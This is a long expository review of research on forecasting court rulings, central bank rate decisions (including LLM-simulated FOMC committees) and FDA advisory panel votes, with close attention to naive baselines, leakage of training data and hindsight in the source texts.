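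The right base rate also depends on the stage a case has reached. Most Strasbourg cases that reach a judgment end in a finding of violation, but very few applications get that far. According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible in 2020 and decided 1,901 in judgments. Even if all 1,901 had succeeded, they would have made up fewer than 5 percent of the two groups combined. "Violation" is therefore a good naive forecast for a case that is certain to reach judgment, but it would usually be wrong for a new application.

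### Testing on later years

A University of Groningen group, including some of the researchers who studied pending applications, extended the word-counting method to nine articles of the Convention. They removed the "Law" section because it often reveals the outcome. In *Palau-Martinez v. France*, for example, that section includes the statement that the court "has found a violation". Medvedeva and colleagues think that leaving such passages in made the 2016 results too optimistic. The effect on the 79 percent figure was probably small, since the circumstances section alone gave 76 percent accuracy.

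The Groningen model averaged 75 percent accuracy on balanced samples that mixed cases from all years. Mixing the years has the same drawback as shuffling Supreme Court cases, so the researchers ran a second test on Articles 3, 6 and 8, the three with the most cases. They trained the model on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014–2015 and from 2016–2017. They also trained it only on cases up to 2005 and tested it on cases from 2016–2017.

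Accuracy on these articles was 77 percent when the years were mixed together and between 58 and 68 percent when the model classified cases later than those it was trained on. The model's lead over random guessing fell from 27 points to between 8 and 18, and tended to be smaller when the gap between training and test cases was longer. A shortage of training cases doesn't explain most of this drop, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers cut the mixed-year training set to the size of the pre-2013 one. A shortage may explain part of the drop in the ten-year test, where the model had only 112 training cases for Article 3.

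The law and the disputes seem to have changed enough to make old patterns less useful. The researchers point out that Article 8 protects private correspondence, which looked very different forty years ago. Even this stricter test isn't a forecast, because the model's input still came from accounts of the facts in finished judgments.

### Using only earlier documents

Medvedeva and colleagues tested forecasting on the Strasbourg court's communicated cases, matching each one to its eventual decision. They built two sets of models for the same cases, one using the communicated summary and the other using the facts in the final judgment. They found forecasting from the summaries much harder than classifying the judgments. An earlier online system from the same group, which also used communicated cases, was right about 70 percent of the time, but that figure means little without the share of violations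 among its test cases.

Hindsight may explain part of the gap, but so may a difference in information. The communicated summary gives the applicant's version of events, while the final judgment also includes the government's side, so the classifiers had more real information as well as text written by people who knew the result. Forecasters do get some help from the court's questions to the government, though. In *Arki v. Hungary*, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment, which shows how it understood the complaint at that stage.

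The few other attempts at forecasting that Medvedeva and colleagues review had modest results. A model of German tax appeals had an average F-score of 0.57. In another study, a model predicted whether the bar association would investigate or close misconduct complaints against American attorneys. It scored at most 0.52 using the text of the complaint alone, and 0.55 with added details such as the attorney's history. The score reached 0.70 once the model also had the codes that intake staff assigned to the allegations, so much of the useful signal came from officials who had already begun to assess the complaint.

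Researchers have also studied courts in India, Canada, Thailand and the United Kingdom, but mostly by classifying finished judgments.

When no earlier documents exist, researchers can try to remove later information from the text they have. The *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which covers patients' appeals against insurers rather than court cases, extracts the parts of case summaries that reflect what a patient would have known before appealing, and describes the result as true forecasting. This removes the most obvious clues to the outcome, but somebody still chose and worded the remaining sentences after the appeal was over.

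### Issues in dispute and findings of fact

*Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models* (Manathunga and Doan, 2026) compares how well language models predict the outcome of a dispute from a little text about it and from a full written account. It uses North Carolina Industrial Commission decisions from 1990 to 2024 on whether injured workers were owed benefits. A single deputy commissioner makes each decision, so there is no panel vote to predict.

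The researchers had eight language models classify each case by whether the worker won. One version of the test gave the models only the issues in dispute, which the worker would normally know before the hearing. The other gave them the deputy commissioner's findings of fact. The researchers also trained eleven conventional text classifiers on four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest.

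| Text used | Language models, average | Best conventional classifier | Always predict that the worker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in dispute | 51.0% | 69.3% | 63.3% |
| Findings of fact | 83.7% | 77.1% | 64.5% |

The naive baseline always predicts that the worker wins, because workers usually do. The language models beat it by 19 points when given the findings, but did 12 points worse than it when given only the issues.

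Part of that failure comes from not accounting for the base rate, which is how often workers win. The published figures imply that, given only the issues, the language models predicted a win for the worker in about 35 percent of cases on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in about 3 percent. Their prompts did not include the base rate, whereas the conventional classifiers could learn it from their training cases, and the best of those classifiers beat the baseline by six points. Adding the base rate to the prompt might well have fixed much of the problem.

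The amount of text also matters. After the researchers removed common words, the typical issues section had 37 words and the typical findings section had 625. An issues section may contain only a statement that the parties disagree about whether an injury is compensable, which gives any forecaster very little information. The two tests also covered somewhat different cases, since 14,225 records had findings and only 6,103 had issues.

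Hindsight remains, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the extra information. Manathunga and Doan assume that the findings "exist beforehand" and only take some effort to uncover. The injury and the medical records do exist beforehand, but the text of the findings does not. The deputy commissioner writes it after hearing the witnesses, in the same document that announces the award. One sample finding records a doctor's opinion that growths on a worker's hands were unrelated to the accident, and notes that the doctor confirmed this under questioning. A reader could guess from that passage that the claim for the hands was denied.

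The researchers suggest that insurers could use language models earlier, on incident reports and routine factual summaries, but they didn't test this. A good test would give the models the medical records and statements available before the hearing, and leave out everything the deputy commissioner wrote.

The models may also have seen some of these public decisions in training, as may models used to simulate past interest-rate decisions. Manathunga and Doan removed names and dates from the cases, then asked two of the models to identify them. Neither could, so the models probably weren't simply recalling the cases, but the researchers couldn't assemble a set of decisions made after the models' training cutoffs.

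### Judges' names and the French ban

The Groningen group also tested a model that was given only the surnames of the judges on each panel. It classified 65 percent of the balanced cases correctly.

Judges' surnames reveal more than who is judging, so predicting outcomes from them does not show that the outcome depends heavily on the judges. The judge from the accused country always sits on the panel, so that judge's name identifies the country, and the combination of names narrows down the years. A model could learn that complaints against a certain country usually succeed without learning anything about a judge's leanings. The model's data also included only each panel's decision, not how the individual judges voted.

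Running the same experiment on French judges would be a crime in France. Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 2019 forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional behavior. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on the grounds that profiling could lead to pressure on judges or encourage litigants to seek out favorable courts.

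Under France's ban on building a record for each named judge, researchers can still count outcomes by subject and train models on judgments without the judges' names. Nearly every vote-level model of the US Supreme Court starts from such records. French courts decide in secret and don't publish individual votes, so the obvious way to estimate one judge's leanings would be to compare panels with and without that judge. The ban rules out that comparison, so forecasters of French courts have only outcomes to work with.

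## Simulated central bank committees

Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), unlike French judges, leave a long public record under their own names. They give speeches between meetings, and the committee announces who dissented and releases full transcripts five years later. Several research groups have used this record to build a language-model version of each member and have the simulated members discuss the economy and vote, much as another researcher did with the nine justices. Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico*, the simulation with the longest test record, correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, cut or hold its rate at 91 percent of 218 past meetings. From September 2023 to June 2026, though, it did no better than assuming the committee would repeat its last decision.

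### How the simulation runs a meeting

For each meeting, Kazinnik and Sinclair give the simulation the previous meeting's rate and statement, along with the economic figures available at the time rather than later revisions. For current meetings, twelve research agents, one per Federal Reserve district, also search the web and write up local conditions, imitating the Beige Book, the Fed's regional survey.

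Each of the twelve voting members gets a persona, which is a written profile drawn from biography, past policy leanings and recent speeches. It describes how far the member is a hawk, inclined toward higher rates, or a dove, inclined toward lower ones. The profile of Kevin Warsh, for instance, describes a committed opponent of inflation who nevertheless favored rate cuts in early 2026. The language model GPT-4o reads the profile and the data, recommends a rate in the member's name, and gives a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The simulation converts that confidence into a spread around the recommended rate:

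σ = 25 × (1 − *c*) / *c* basis points.

A member with 50 percent confidence has a spread of 25 basis points, the size of the committee's usual move, and a member with 80 percent confidence has a spread of about 6 basis points.

The chair opens the discussion by describing the main tension, such as stubborn inflation alongside a weak job market, without naming a rate. Members then speak in turn about the economy only, the most junior first. After the chair sums up, a second round begins in which each member names the rate he or she now favors. Listeners treat each argument as a noisy signal and move toward it by the fraction

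σ² / (σ² + *s*²),

where *s* is the noise in the signal. Suppose *s* is 10 basis points and a speaker argues for a rate 25 basis points above what the listener wants. A listener with 50 percent confidence moves up by about 22 basis points, and one with 80 percent confidence by 7. In practice the members hardly differ in this respect. In the runs for April 2026, their average confidence ranged only from 80.5 to 85 percent.

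The chair then proposes a single rate. Members say whether they support it, are uncomfortable with it or intend to dissent, and the chair may revise the proposal before the vote. The proposal passes if fewer than half the members dissent. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of its members' preferred rates.

### The score on 218 meetings

| Method, February 2000 to June 2026 | Average error, basis points | Right on rise, cut or hold |
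|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% (198 of 218) |
| Same opinions, combined without discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% (203) |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1% (144) |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% (62) |

The simulation correctly predicted 54 more meetings than a forecast of no change did, a margin too large to be explained by luck. It correctly predicted 39 of 40 rises and 29 of 34 cuts but underestimated large moves. In 2022, when the committee was raising its rate by three-quarters of a percentage point at a time, the simulated members typically chose about half a point.

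Discussion did not improve the forecasts. The method in the second row of the table puts the same twelve recommendations through a mathematical voting model instead, and it was right at five more meetings than the simulated discussion. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed the discussion from the simulation, the average error fell slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 basis points. Discussion did increase agreement, since removing the round on the economy or the chair's opening raised dissent by roughly 40 percent. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from the separate recommendations. Fewer than twelve may be enough, but the baselines don't test this because they don't include a single language model asked once.

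Each run starts from the true previous rate and statement, so the 91 percent score applies only to forecasts one meeting ahead. Using this information is fair because any forecaster would have it, but the statement often gives clues about the next move. In an earlier version of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair also ran a chained test, in which each meeting started from the previous simulated decision and errors could build up over 25 years. Accuracy in this test was much lower, as the European Central Bank economist Fédéric Holm-Hadulla noted when he discussed the paper at a conference (Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*).

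The score has also risen quickly. In March 2026 the simulation got the direction right at 77.2 percent of 215 meetings, and in July at 90.8 percent of nearly the same ones. The March version set the final rate by blending the chair's proposal with the committee's median, while the July version adopts the chair's proposal unchanged. There may be good reasons for that change, but researchers who revise a model after seeing its score on a set of meetings can easily keep changes that happen to suit those meetings, which makes the later score a less reliable guide to new ones.

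### The meetings after the training cutoff

GPT-4o's training text ends in October 2023. When asked about past meetings with no economic data in the prompt, it gave the correct rate change for 97.2 percent of them. The simulation's average error hardly changed after the cutoff, but it predicted direction less accurately. It got the direction right for 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026 (78.3 percent), compared with 180 of the 195 earlier meetings (92.3 percent). All but one of those 23 meetings came after the cutoff. If the simulation's 20 errors in direction had fallen at random across all the meetings, the chance of five or more falling in the later period would have been about 5 percent.

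Memory may explain the difference, but these meetings may also have been harder to predict. The simulation did almost as badly between 2015 and 2019, when it was right 79 percent of the time, even though the model could have remembered those meetings.

The committee held its rate at 17 of the 23 meetings: the last three of 2023, five in 2024, five in 2025 and the first four of 2026. Always predicting a hold would have been right at those 17 meetings, or 74 percent of the time, while the simulation was right at 18. Predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision would also have been right at 18, missing only the changes of course in September 2023, September 2024, January 2025, September 2025 and January 2026. Starting from January 2022 instead adds 13 meetings and the steepest rate rises in decades. Over that longer period, the simulation was right at 29 meetings and the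 repeat-the-last-decision rule at 28.

The two methods may have been right at different meetings, and a method that predicts turning points is more useful than one that can't. But Kazinnik and Sinclair don't include the rule among their baselines, and it is much harder to beat than a forecast of no change.

The researchers have also recorded some forecasts in advance. On April 10, 2026, an earlier version of the simulation predicted a rate of 3.5 percent for the April meeting and 3.75 percent for June. The committee held the rate at a midpoint of 3.625 percent both times, so the researchers score the forecasts as a wrongly predicted cut and a wrongly predicted rise. A corrected version gets both meetings right, but only in hindsight.

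The same batch of forecasts gave a rate of 3.583 percent for July, when the committee held again, and 3.75 percent for September. In September all twelve members voted to raise the rate by a quarter point, the first rise since July 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). If 3.75 percent counts as a predicted rise in September, as it did in June, the batch was right about two of four meetings, while always predicting a hold would have been right about three. However, some of these forecasts were made five months ahead, which is much harder than forecasting in the week of the meeting.

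### The forecast traders already provide

Fed funds futures prices provide a public forecast of what the FOMC will do. These contracts pay out according to the average overnight interest rate over a calendar month, so their price reflects the average traders expect.

Take a meeting that ends on September 16, with the new rate in force for the last 14 days of the month. Suppose the old rate is 3.625 percent and the futures price implies an average of 3.72 percent. Then

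3.72 = (16/30) × 3.625 + (14/30) × *r*,

which gives an expected new rate *r* of about 3.83 percent. That is 20 basis points above the old rate. If the only real possibilities are a hold and a quarter-point rise, traders are putting the chance of a rise at about 81 percent.

The futures price already reflects the economic data, the members' speeches and their past dissents. In the last few days before a scheduled meeting, it usually indicates the direction of the decision correctly. A simulation is useful for forecasting only if it beats the futures price at the same time, or improves a forecast that already includes that price. None of the published simulation studies appears to report how futures alone would have scored on its test meetings. Kazinnik and Sinclair plan to store the Kalshi and Polymarket odds alongside each forecast from July 2026 on, which would make the comparison possible.

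In September 2024 the committee cut its rate by half a point. Futures traders had been sure of a cut but not of its size. In the backtest, the simulated committee settled on 5.33 percent, compared with 5.375 percent before the cut. The paper describes this as a quarter-point step, but it is practically a forecast of no change, so the futures were more accurate.

The next meeting ends on December 9, 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* that, after the October hold, traders were betting on a rise in December. Meetings like this are more informative than most, because the futures and the rule of always predicting a hold give different predictions.

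### Four other simulations

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive score, for a system that was given futures prices. The system simulated the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024. One agent reads the probabilities implied by futures, another drafts three policy options, and three more, each representing a type of committee member, debate the options and vote. The best version was right on direction at all 16 meetings and on the exact size of the move at 15. Always predicting a hold would have been right at nine meetings, and repeating the last decision would have been right at twelve.

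Since the inputs run until two days before each meeting, most of the system's accuracy may well come from the futures data. Hou and colleagues compare several ways of prompting the agents, but they don't report a run without that data, which would have shown how much the agents add. Six of the 16 meetings also took place before GPT-4o's training cutoff. The researchers argue that the system's emphasis on reasoning about the institution reduces the risk of leakage. That seems optimistic, because a model that has memorized an outcome can still generate a sensible argument for it.

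*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Fed's eight meetings of 2018 and predicted six of the decisions correctly. Its agents read Tealbook A, a confidential staff analysis that the Fed publishes only after five years, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The model had also trained on text from well after 2018. Always predicting a hold would have been right four times. The chair then held press conferences at only every other meeting, and the committee had made all its recent rate rises at those meetings. Predicting a rise whenever a press conference was due, and a hold otherwise, would have been right all eight times. Futures prices reflected the same pattern.

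*MiniFed* also scores individual votes, and the simulated members voted in the same direction as their real counterparts in 26 of 40. The real committee was unanimous all year, so every mismatch came from a simulated member who misjudged the economy or disagreed with colleagues when the real person did not.

*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) simulates a debate of up to ten rounds among seven agents, of which two are hawks, two are doves and three are neutral. The agents forecast the rate decision two weeks before the meeting from the Beige Book, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. The researchers picked 60 meetings, half of them holds, and left out long runs of identical decisions because those are too easy to predict.

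The agents got 31 of the 60 right, one more than always predicting a hold would have. They never predicted a cut when the committee raised its rate, or a rise when it cut. Four of their six predicted cuts were correct, though only a quarter of the meetings ended in a cut. As with some of the Supreme Court models, the agents had some ability to predict the rarer outcomes, but it hardly improved accuracy. Debate raised their F1 score from 0.42 to 0.48, which contrasts with Kazinnik and Sinclair's result, though the gain amounts to a handful of meetings. Takano and colleagues don't compare the agents with futures. That comparison would be fairer than most, because traders are less certain two weeks before a meeting than on the eve.

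Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, build personas of 17 officials from 24,333 extracts of speeches, testimony and transcripts. They ask each persona 30 questions about monetary policy, measure how hawkish the wording of the answers is, and average the results into an index. A simple classifier then uses the index to predict the decision. When they instead asked the personas to vote directly, the answers tended toward "hold" and were right only 53 percent of the time.

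The index was right at 22 of 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025, compared with 15 for always predicting a hold and 25 for repeating the last decision. It correctly predicted two of the seven decisions that differed from the previous one, which the repeating rule always misses. But it missed all six cuts, all of which came after its model's training cutoff. Helm and Dassori report that after the cutoff it was only as accurate as always predicting a hold, so it must have predicted every hold in that period correctly.

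Their work also shows how easily leakage can occur. Transcripts carry the date of the meeting but are published five years later. When the researchers filed them under the meeting date, the personas could read text that was still secret at the time, and accuracy rose from 69 to 75 percent.

| Simulation | Meetings | Right on direction | Always hold | Repeat last decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair, from September 2023 | 23 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
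| Helm and Dassori, 2022–2025 | 32 | 22 | 15 | 25 |
| Hou and colleagues, 2023–2024 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Seok and colleagues, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Takano and colleagues, selected meetings | 60 | 31 | 30 | not reported |

Only the system that could see the futures prices clearly beat both simple rules.

### Who will dissent

Simulating named members should be most useful for predicting which of them will vote against the chair, which futures prices don't show. Nobody appears to have published a proper test of this.

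Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated members dissent about as often as real ones, but only because the researchers set the threshold for dissent to reproduce the historical rate of 4 to 8 percent of votes. A program that picked dissenters at random could also match that rate, but it would identify the actual dissenters no more often than chance.

In the March version's baseline simulation of the July 2025 meeting, the committee held its rate with essentially no dissents. The real committee also held its rate, but two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a cut.

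The July paper lists the rate each simulated member initially favored for April 2026, using data from April 10. The five furthest from the committee's center were Stephen Miran and Waller on the low side, and Beth Hammack, Lorie Logan and Bowman on the high side. Four actual members dissented that month, and three of them (Miran, Hammack and Logan) were among these five. This is a reasonable result, but five names picked at random from the eleven members other than the chair would include at least three of the four dissenters about 20 percent of the time.

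The simulation treats the fourth dissenter, Neel Kashkari, as a dove, but he sided with the hawks over the wording of the statement. It was more clearly wrong about Lisa Cook. Her persona was among the most dovish on the simulated committee, but in October 2026 she and Hammack pushed for a quarter-point rise. Her views may have changed as inflation rose, but a useful simulation would have to track such changes.

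The paper's results for simulated dissents in 2026 are contradictory. For the scenario in which Jerome Powell stays on as chair and oil prices stabilize, the text reports 1.7 dissents per meeting, mostly by the doves Kashkari and Waller. A summary table for the same scenario reports 0.37 per meeting and lists the hawks Logan, Hammack and Bowman.

Any future test should include a naive baseline for dissenters as well. An obvious one is to predict that whoever dissented last time, and still has a vote, will dissent again. From October 2025 to April 2026 it would have worked like this:

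| Meeting | Predicted dissenters | Actual dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Miran | Miran, Schmid |
| December 2025 | Miran, Schmid | Miran, Schmid, Goolsbee |
| January 2026 | Miran | Miran, Waller |
| March 2026 | Miran, Waller | Miran |
| April 2026 | Miran | Miran, Hammack, Kashkari, Logan |

Six of the rule's seven predictions were right, and it found six of the twelve dissents, for an F1 score of 0.63. This was largely because Miran voted for lower rates than the committee chose at all of these meetings. The rule then failed completely in the autumn. Three members dissented in July, none in September, and Hammack and Cook in October, so it would have wrongly named three people in September and missed both dissenters in October.

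The accuracy of individual personas also matters for the experiments that Kazinnik and Sinclair run on their committee. In one, they simulate rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, and replace four of the twelve members with either well-known hawks or well-known doves. After four meetings, the hawkish committee's rate is 168 basis points higher than the dovish one's. Replacing Powell with Warsh changes almost nothing. A good record on rate decisions doesn't support these claims about who matters on the committee, because twelve personas can be wrong about the people they represent and still produce the right median.

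### The Bank of England

The Bank of England would be a harder test. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee are each publicly accountable for their own votes, and they often disagree. A forecaster who predicts that every member will side with the majority gets more than nine votes in ten right at the Fed, but only five of nine at a Bank of England meeting that splits 5–4.

In February 2026, analysts expected the Bank of England's committee to vote 7–2 to hold the rate at 3.75 percent. The committee did hold, but by 5–4, with Sarah Breeden, Swati Dhingra, Dave Ramsden and Alan Taylor voting for a cut. The analysts correctly predicted the decision but got at least two of the nine votes wrong.

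The analysts could have done better by looking at the previous two meetings. In November 2025, the same four members wanted a cut and lost 5–4. In December, Governor Andrew Bailey joined them and the committee cut its rate, again by 5–4. In February he switched back, and no other member changed sides across the three meetings. Repeating each member's December vote would have got eight of nine votes right in February but the outcome wrong, because Bailey's switch changed the majority.

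Minority votes also help predict the next decision. *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) measured the gap between the average rate that members voted for and the rate the committee adopted. In November 2025, for example, five members voted for 4 percent and four for 3.75 percent, so the average was 3.89 percent, 11 basis points below the adopted rate. A negative gap suggests that a cut is more likely at the next meeting, and the committee did cut in December. The average vote in December was 11 basis points above the adopted rate, and the committee then stopped cutting.

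Two meetings prove little, but Gerlach-Kristen found the same tendency across the committee's early years, even after accounting for the expectations built into market interest rates. The Fed simulations lack this kind of evidence that members' votes add something to what traders already know.

By this measure, the February vote was twice as strong a sign of a coming cut as the expected 7–2 vote would have been. But such a signal can go out of date quickly. Within weeks, a disruption linked to Iran was driving up oil prices, and no one could have predicted from the February votes how the nine members would respond.

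## The voting record of FDA advisory panels

Nobody appears to have published a system that forecasts an FDA advisory panel's vote before the panel meets. Researchers have used past meetings to count the votes, model how members reach them and compare the panels' advice with the agency's decisions. Their work shows how predictable the panels might be and what baseline an AI forecaster would have to beat, but not how well one would do.

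The closest attempts simulate committees that advise health systems on whether to pay for a drug. Reason, Klijn and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Simulate HTA Committee Discussions?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to simulate one such committee's discussion of a lung cancer treatment, but a single case is too few to measure accuracy. Other researchers simulated a 14-member panel for Canada's drug agency and tested it on recommendations published after the model's training cutoff. The system was right in 93 percent of the 44 cases where it was confident. It abstained on five more, and its best guess was right in only two of them. Counting those guesses, its accuracy falls to 88 percent, below the 92 percent achieved by always predicting the most common recommendation.

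Simulating individual FDA panelists would be harder than simulating Fed officials, because most panelists have cast few votes. For *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) collected 10,390 yes-or-no votes cast by 1,647 people between 2007 and early 2020, an average of about six each. By comparison, a Supreme Court justice casts more than fifty votes a year.

### How often panels vote yes

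The panels cast those votes on 803 questions at 361 meetings. On most questions, a "yes" vote supports a company's product. On about a fifth, the FDA had put forward a broader proposal, and a "yes" vote agrees with it. A majority voted yes on 75 percent of the questions. The panels were unanimous on 39 percent, and on average 86 percent of voters were on the winning side.

Always predicting "yes" would therefore get 75 percent of outcomes right. It would also get about 68 percent of individual votes right, assuming that winning majorities are about the same size whichever side wins. A forecaster who knew every outcome and predicted that all members would vote with the majority would get 86 percent of votes right.

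The rates vary a great deal from one committee to another:

| Committee | Questions | Majority voted yes | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood products | 24 | 96% | 42% |
| Vaccines | 15 | 93% | 53% |
| Pharmacy compounding | 59 | 92% | 49% |
| Pediatric | 79 | 90% | 76% |
| Medical devices | 189 | 85% | 41% |
| Endocrine and metabolic drugs | 64 | 71% | 30% |
| Antimicrobial drugs | 65 | 70% | 28% |
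| Heart and kidney drugs | 44 | 55% | 30% |
| Cancer drugs | 64 | 49% | 28% |
| Reproductive and urologic drugs | 30 | 41% | 23% |

A forecaster who uses each committee's own "yes" rate, instead of 75 percent for all of them, lowers the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.164, a skill score of about 12 percent. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the rates are calculated from the same votes the forecaster is predicting. Accuracy barely improves, with about six more correct predictions out of 803, because the best guess changes from "yes" to "no" only for the committees on cancer drugs and reproductive drugs.

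For prescription drugs alone, "yes" is less common. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reviewed all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Panels voted on whether to approve a new drug at 219 of these meetings, with 149 panels (68 percent) in favor, 66 against and four tied. Panels supported new uses for existing drugs at 36 of 59 meetings (61 percent). When a panel voted on several questions about a drug, the researchers counted the meeting as favorable if any answer was favorable, so these rates may be slightly high. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*, a smaller study of the stomach and bowel drugs committee, also found that 68 percent of 34 voting meetings between 1998 and 2018 ended in a favorable recommendation.

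New drugs that went to a panel twice had the most one-sided record. All eight won the second vote, including six that had lost the first. Companies presumably return only when they have better data or a narrower request, and the FDA has to agree to another meeting. Eight cases are few, but the overall rate of 68 percent is probably too low a forecast for a drug on its second visit.

### Why the agency is a separate forecast

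Daval and colleagues also checked what the FDA did after each vote. By November 2022 it had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes, or 88 percent. But the agreement depends on which way the panel voted and how long one waits:

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a favorable vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Approved after an unfavorable vote | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
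| Accuracy of always predicting approval | 63% | 78% |
| Accuracy of predicting that the FDA follows the panel | 86% | 88% |

The later column leaves out eight votes that a second vote replaced. Following the panel is slightly more accurate over the longer period than over one year, but its lead over the naive baseline falls from 23 points to ten because the FDA eventually approves most of these drugs. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one.

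Craven (2023) reports in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* that Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, thinks the difference between 97 percent and 67 percent agreement suggests that the FDA has been looking for reasons to approve drugs. The one-year figures don't support this well, because by then the agency had followed 85 percent of favorable votes and 88 percent of unfavorable ones. Many of the later approvals came after new trial results that the panel never saw. The FDA overruled its advisers more clearly on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib. Panels voted to delay both drugs until more trial results arrived, and the FDA approved them without waiting.

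Before the meeting, somebody forecasting the agency's decision has to forecast the panel first. If *q* is the chance of a favorable vote, the one-year rates give

chance of approval within a year = 0.85*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*).

A forecaster who thinks the panel is equally likely to vote either way should therefore put the chance of approval at about 49 percent. Once the vote is public, the forecast should move to 85 percent if the vote was favorable or 12 percent if it was unfavorable. Forecasts of approval within a year that use the vote have a Brier score about half that of always forecasting the base rate. A study that used panel votes to predict approvals would look impressive for this reason, but its results would provide no evidence about how well the votes themselves can be predicted.

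By November 2022, the FDA had not approved five drugs that panels had supported, including volanesorsen, which its panel backed 12 to 8 in 2018.

It is unclear why the FDA and its panels agree so often. Daval and colleagues suggest that the panels may persuade the FDA, that the advisers may anticipate a decision the agency was going to make anyway, or that the FDA may set up the meeting to favor the answer it wants. If either of the last two is common, the best predictor of a panel's vote could be what the agency's staff have written about the drug.

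### Turning speeches into signals

Canen and Iaryczower used their data to build a model of how a panel reaches its decision. At a typical meeting, FDA researchers and the company present their evidence, members ask questions, and everyone votes at once and then explains their vote. To learn how people talk when they favor a product and when they don't, Canen and Iaryczower fitted a LASSO regression to these explanations. It predicts votes from words and two-word phrases, many of which it gives no weight. They then applied the regression to the presenters' speech, cut into batches of 300 terms. Each batch gets a signal, which is higher the more the batch sounds like a yes voter, and zero favors neither side.

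The model assumes that each product is either good or bad. Signals average *μ*₁ for good products and *μ*₀ for bad ones, with spread *ρ*. After hearing a batch with signal *s*, members change their log odds that the product is good by

((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *ρ*²) × (*s* − (*μ*₁ + *μ*₀)/2).

Each member votes yes if the log odds exceed a personal threshold, which reflects the member's prior beliefs and how much they mind approving a bad product compared with rejecting a good one.

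For the cancer drugs committee, the estimated average signal is 0.53 for good products and 0.23 for bad ones, with a spread of 0.47. A batch with a signal of 0.7 raises a 50 percent belief that the product is good to about 61 percent. A batch with a signal of 0.3 slightly lowers the same 50 percent belief, even though its wording is somewhat favorable, because presenters sound fairly positive about bad products too.

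The cancer committee heard about 58 batches per meeting. Under the model, after that many batches, members would put the odds that a typical good product is good at more than 100,000 to one. Real panelists disagree too often to be that sure. The model treats every batch as new evidence, but presenters may spend hours on the same trial.

The beliefs it calculates are also weak predictors of votes. Higher beliefs go with more yes votes, and the link is too consistent to be chance, but each unit of log odds raises the probability of a yes by less than half a percentage point. Moving from near certainty that a product is bad to near certainty that it is good (log odds of −12 to +12) adds only about 8 to 12 points. In the versions of this test that did not adjust for differences between committees, belief and the recorded traits of members and cases together explained 5 to 8 percent of the variation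 in votes.

Knowing who sits on the panel helps even less. On the same question, government scientists were about six percentage points less likely to vote yes, other things equal, and physicians about two points more likely. All the recorded traits together, including publications, employer and experience, explained around 1 percent of the variation among people voting on the same question. Canen and Iaryczower find that members' thresholds differ far more between cases than between people judging the same case, and that simulated changes in membership had mixed effects. At the Fed, by contrast, a few officials account for many of the dissents. A forecaster of FDA panel votes should probably spend most of the available time studying the drug.

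The fitted model tracks real approval rates closely, but this doesn't show that it can forecast votes. It gives each question its own adjustment, estimated from the votes on that question, and the researchers attribute the close fit to these adjustments. A new question has no adjustment until the panel has voted. The signals also come from the meeting, so even a version without the adjustments could forecast the vote only shortly before it happens.

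The researchers also estimate that seven of the fifteen committees would make the correct recommendation more than 80 percent of the time, and that four would do so less than half the time. A recommendation counts as correct if it matches the good or bad state that the model infers from speech, regardless of how the drug later performed in patients.

### Did members copy one another?

Until 2007, panelists voted aloud one after another, so the last to vote had heard everyone else. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, before and after the change to simultaneous voting. Panels were unanimous on about 45 percent of questions before the change and 26 percent after it.

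The researchers attribute most of the fall to better discussion, rather than to late voters no longer copying early ones. Members who can't watch their colleagues vote have more reason to ask them beforehand what they think. After 2007, members put more of their questions to one another, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. Once the researchers account for that wider range, the direct effect of the voting method shrinks by more than half, and they can no longer distinguish it from zero.

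This doesn't prove that a wide-ranging discussion causes a split vote, because a difficult drug could produce both.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, find more copying. They estimate that around half of panelists were willing to vote against their own judgment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panelists did so in 9 percent of sequential votes. This would be more than enough to explain the fall in unanimity. About 13 people vote on a typical question, so if one or two dissenters joined the majority on 19 percent of questions, only about 2 percent of all votes would change. The two studies are compatible only if most of the copying happened on questions that stayed divided anyway, or if the wider discussion mattered less than it seems.

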